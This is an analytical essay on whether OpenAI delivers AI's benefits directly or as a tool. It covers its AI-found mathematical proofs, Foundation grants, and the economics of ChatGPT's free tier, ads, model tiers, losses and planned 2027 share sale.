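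Six weeks later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and translated it the next day into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around.

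These are real cases of direct delivery, since OpenAI chose the problems, ran the AI, and gave the results away. Altman never wrote in his post that OpenAI would stop doing such things, and anyone who took the post to mean that was wrong.

Mathematics is, however, the easiest field to deliver benefits in directly. A proof is finished once it is correct, and anyone can copy it for free. A drug needs trials, a manufacturer and doctors to prescribe it, so an AI company that found a promising molecule would depend on other people for most of the work. The proofs are also advertising for the models that OpenAI sells. Although they show that OpenAI can deliver a discovery by itself, they are weak evidence that it could deliver a cure.

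The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes suggests a drawback of OpenAI both supplying AI tools and using AI itself. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been using OpenAI's coding tool, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Whoever is right, a researcher who pays to use OpenAI's tools may now also be competing with OpenAI for the same result, which would not happen if the company only supplied tools.

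In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, included both OpenAI's own use of AI and use by other people. One of the company's three main goals is an automated AI researcher, and they believed that AI systems working with OpenAI's staff might do "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028. Another is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use however they choose. The third is to accelerate the economy, partly through faster scientific progress, but they did not specify whether OpenAI or its customers would make the discoveries.

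OpenAI would use the automated researcher itself, as in the first conception, but mainly to make better AI, which it would then offer to others. Altman and Pachocki also want to use it for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and argue that fast progress there will require AI. If OpenAI published that research, everyone could benefit from it directly.

Their short history of the company supports this reading. OpenAI did research toward AGI in its first phase and became a product company in its second. In the third, now beginning, it has to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. OpenAI does not use AGI on the world's behalf in any of these phases. Their list of things people will do with AI even includes "make a scientific discovery".

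The automated researcher could still put OpenAI in the position Altman warns about. If it speeds up research as much as he and Pachocki expect, whoever runs the strongest version will pull ahead of everyone using last year's model. Altman and Pachocki write that a few institutions should not control most of the capability, but they don't promise to give outsiders the research system at the same time as OpenAI's own staff.

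### What the OpenAI Foundation does with its share

The Foundation could in principle revive the idea of using AI to benefit people directly, because it has a charitable purpose and a large stake in a company with some of the best AI in the world. Altman said in the May 2025 letter that he wanted the nonprofit to become the most effective in history, "focused on using AI to enable the highest-leverage outcomes for people".

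So far the Foundation has mainly promised and given money. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, it made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to protecting society against risks from AI. It set no deadline for spending the money. The health work was to start with open datasets and funding for scientists. In December 2025 the Foundation announced grants to 208 nonprofits from a separate $50 million fund. The grants totaled $40.5 million, which is useful to the recipients but tiny compared with the $25 billion commitment.

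The grants, which pay other people to do good with or without AI, were close to what OpenAI's own advisers had recommended. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) told OpenAI to "go big, and go bold", and suggested starting with fast emergency grants for community organizing, health and science. The commission also wanted ordinary people to have more influence over how companies design and deploy AI.

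A cure from the Foundation's health program might reach patients on the same terms as one OpenAI found itself. But outside scientists would have done the work and chosen whether and how to use AI. This is closer to the 2019 idea of passing on AGI's earnings than to the conception in Altman's post. It also relies on providing AI as a tool, since most of the Foundation's wealth is stock in a company that makes its money by selling access to AI.

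## How free access to ChatGPT has been paid for

The plan in Altman's post to have paying customers help fund free service has only partly worked. ChatGPT is still free and has about ten times as many users as it had in May 2024. But OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its spending, and investors cover most of the rest. Free users now see ads in many countries and no longer get OpenAI's best model.

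### What free and paying users got in 2024

At launch, free users' message limit for GPT-4o varied with usage and demand. OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT would switch anyone who reached the limit to GPT-3.5. Free users also got web search, data analysis and file uploads. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could send GPT-4o up to five times as many messages as free users, and companies on the Team and Enterprise plans had even higher limits. Developers using the API paid for the amount of text the model processed and generated.

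The fallback to GPT-3.5 was probably cheap for OpenAI. Willison (2024) listed that model's API price as $1.50 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model generates), so a 300-word answer cost a developer less than a tenth of a cent.

Free users got the top model Altman had advertised, up to the message limit. Willison noted that OpenAI had never directly given its "best" model to people who didn't pay. Subscribers mainly paid for more messages, since OpenAI offered them no better model. One subscriber, writing in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considered canceling and guessed that OpenAI now cared more about selling to companies and developers, but added that this might change once GPT-5 came out.

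### What subscriptions can pay for

If, for illustration, 5 percent of users paid $20 a month and the rest paid nothing, every 100 users would bring in $100 a month, an average of $1 per user. That $100 would have to cover the cost of serving all 100 users, including the five subscribers, who probably use ChatGPT more than the others.

The real share is close to the 5 percent in the illustration. About 6 percent of users paid in the first quarter of 2026, according to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev of an article in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. If they all paid $20, the average across all users would be $1.20. But many people can now choose an $8 plan, and if the 5 percent in the illustration all chose it, the average would be 40 cents.

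Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models for paying and free users between August and December 2025. That is a little under a dollar per month for each of the 905 million people who used ChatGPT in an average week in early 2026. Some of the computing served API customers, so the average ChatGPT user must have cost less. Subscriptions could therefore plausibly pay for much of the computing behind free chats, but they would leave little for staff or for developing the next model.

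### From "without ads" to ads

At least one reader, a writer in The Algorithmic Bridge, took Altman's words "without ads" as a promise and reported that he had said there wouldn't be ads on ChatGPT. Altman had not gone that far in the post, but he did sound reluctant about ads in 2024. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him calling the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort".

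On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would try ads anyway. It began testing them on 9 February with logged-in US adults on the free tier and on Go, the $8 plan. Plus and the more expensive plans stayed ad-free.

Landymore calls this the betrayal of "a core promise", which is too strong, because someone who calls ads a last resort hasn't ruled them out. But OpenAI didn't present them as a last resort. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described the company's subscription and business sales as "already strong" and ads as one part of a diverse revenue model. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars at the time and may well have needed the money, but it didn't give that as its reason.

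OpenAI justified the ads as a way to support access. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it explains that they help fund the expensive computing behind the free and Go tiers, so that people who pay little or nothing can have a better service. This fits the bargain in Altman's post quite well, since advertisers are one more group that OpenAI can charge.

OpenAI shows a labeled ad below an answer and picks it to match the topic of the conversation, so someone planning dinner might see an ad for a meal kit. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may also use past chats to choose the ad. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on their ads but can't read the conversations. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from topics such as health and politics, and from accounts it believed belonged to people under 18.

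Critics object that ads set OpenAI's interests against those of its users. Anthropic mocked the decision in a series of Super Bowl commercials, and Landymore reports that many users were furious. Anthropic sells a competing chatbot, so it had its own reasons to complain, but the objection is serious. A person who asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy wants the best pair for the money, while OpenAI earns more if that person clicks on the advertiser's pair. By late August 2026, advertisers in most campaigns were paying by the click or bidding for results such as a sale. OpenAI also tells advertisers that people explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT, which makes the ads valuable and a conflict of interest more worrying.

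OpenAI replies that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that users dismissed few ads. OpenAI chose and took these measurements itself, and users may leave an ad on the screen because they are ignoring it. The promise also covers only ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI could keep it and still build more of the product around shopping to attract advertisers.

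Users can avoid ads by subscribing to Plus or Pro. When the test began, free users could also turn ads off by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI offered that option only on the free tier, so a Go subscriber who wants no ads has to buy a more expensive plan. In August, Notebookcheck (2026) described the choice as fewer daily messages or a subscription fee. Turning off personalization changes which ads people see but doesn't remove them.

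On 6 August, advertisers could buy ChatGPT ads in seven countries, according to Notebookcheck. By the end of the month they could buy them in more than 40, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about eight cents a month for each of a billion users, compared with a dollar in the subscription example. The figure will probably rise, because OpenAI had only just opened most of these markets.

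### What free users get now

In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free and Go users, apart from safeguards against abuse, but kept limits on images, file uploads and other tools. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also announced a new model for these users, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a button that gives it more time to think. Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol.

Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out that Luna was the smallest model in its family, and The Decoder summed up the change as more chats but a weaker model. Luna was weaker than Sol, but free users probably weren't worse off after the switch. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62 percent less common with Luna than with the previous default model, and 68 percent less common with Sol. The test covered only factual errors, so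 Sol's advantage may be larger on difficult work.

OpenAI kept the same division when it brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, and subscribers to the higher plans get GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A reasoning setting called Pro uses GPT-6 Astra, which also runs OpenAI's new always-on agents. The most expensive individual plan costs $500 a month.

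In 2024, a subscriber paid mainly for more messages with the same model. By late 2026, free users could send as many text messages as they liked, and a subscriber paid for a better model. ChatGPT no longer makes "the best model in the world available for free", although its free model is much more capable than GPT-4o was. It comes closer to meeting Altman's looser aim of giving people "very capable AI tools" for free.

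A small model makes unlimited chats affordable. With a billion users, saving ten cents per person per month saves $1.2 billion a year, which is more than ads were earning in August. Every extra conversation is also another chance to show an ad. OpenAI didn't mention ads when it announced unlimited chats, and it didn't explain what would happen to the option of accepting fewer messages to avoid ads. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese models were also putting pressure on OpenAI, which had cut the API price of Luna a week earlier.

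ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in August 2026, including those who pay. That is well short of the "(hopefully) billions" in Altman's post, but few products have reached so many people.

### Customers, investors and the planned share sale

OpenAI has found "plenty of things to charge for". Besides subscriptions, ads and the API, it sells a programming tool called Codex, which has helped it win business customers. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that businesses accounted for most of its revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). This supports the guess in The Algorithmic Bridge about companies and developers.

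Even so, OpenAI spends far more than it earns. The first-quarter figures below come from daily.dev, and the others from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The losses are "adjusted", which usually means the company has left out some costs, such as pay in shares.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
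| First | $5.7 billion | $6.95 billion | $1.22 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

Over the nine months, OpenAI took in $22.4 billion and lost about $28 billion, so its revenue covered roughly 45% of its spending. It could afford the loss because it had raised $122 billion from investors in March.

SiliconANGLE attributes OpenAI's losses partly to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. Those users cost a lot, but research costs more. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to leaked accounts described by TechSpot, and its revenue that year was about $13 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of running the models comes to nearly $9 billion for the whole year if that cost kept pace with revenue, as Epoch AI assumed. That is less than half of what OpenAI spent on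 research and development, and it includes the computing for paying customers.

On these figures, Altman's bargain worked in a narrow sense in 2025. Customers paid OpenAI more than it cost to run the models for everybody, so their money could cover the computing for free users. This revenue has helped to widen free access, but OpenAI spent most of its money on developing models, and it needed investors to fund that. Free users benefit from this research too, though usually through a smaller model than the one subscribers use.

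More exact figures may have to wait for OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public. OpenAI filed for the sale confidentially in June 2026 and has so far disclosed very little through it, so the figures for 2026 come mostly from reporters' sources and documents reporters have seen. Anthropic published its own filing in November, with third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and the cost of its free tier is still an estimate.

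In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, and called the share sale "another fundraise" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately before then, having cut its target from $30 billion because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). If investors become more reluctant, OpenAI will have to spend less on research, charge its customers more, show more ads or give less away.
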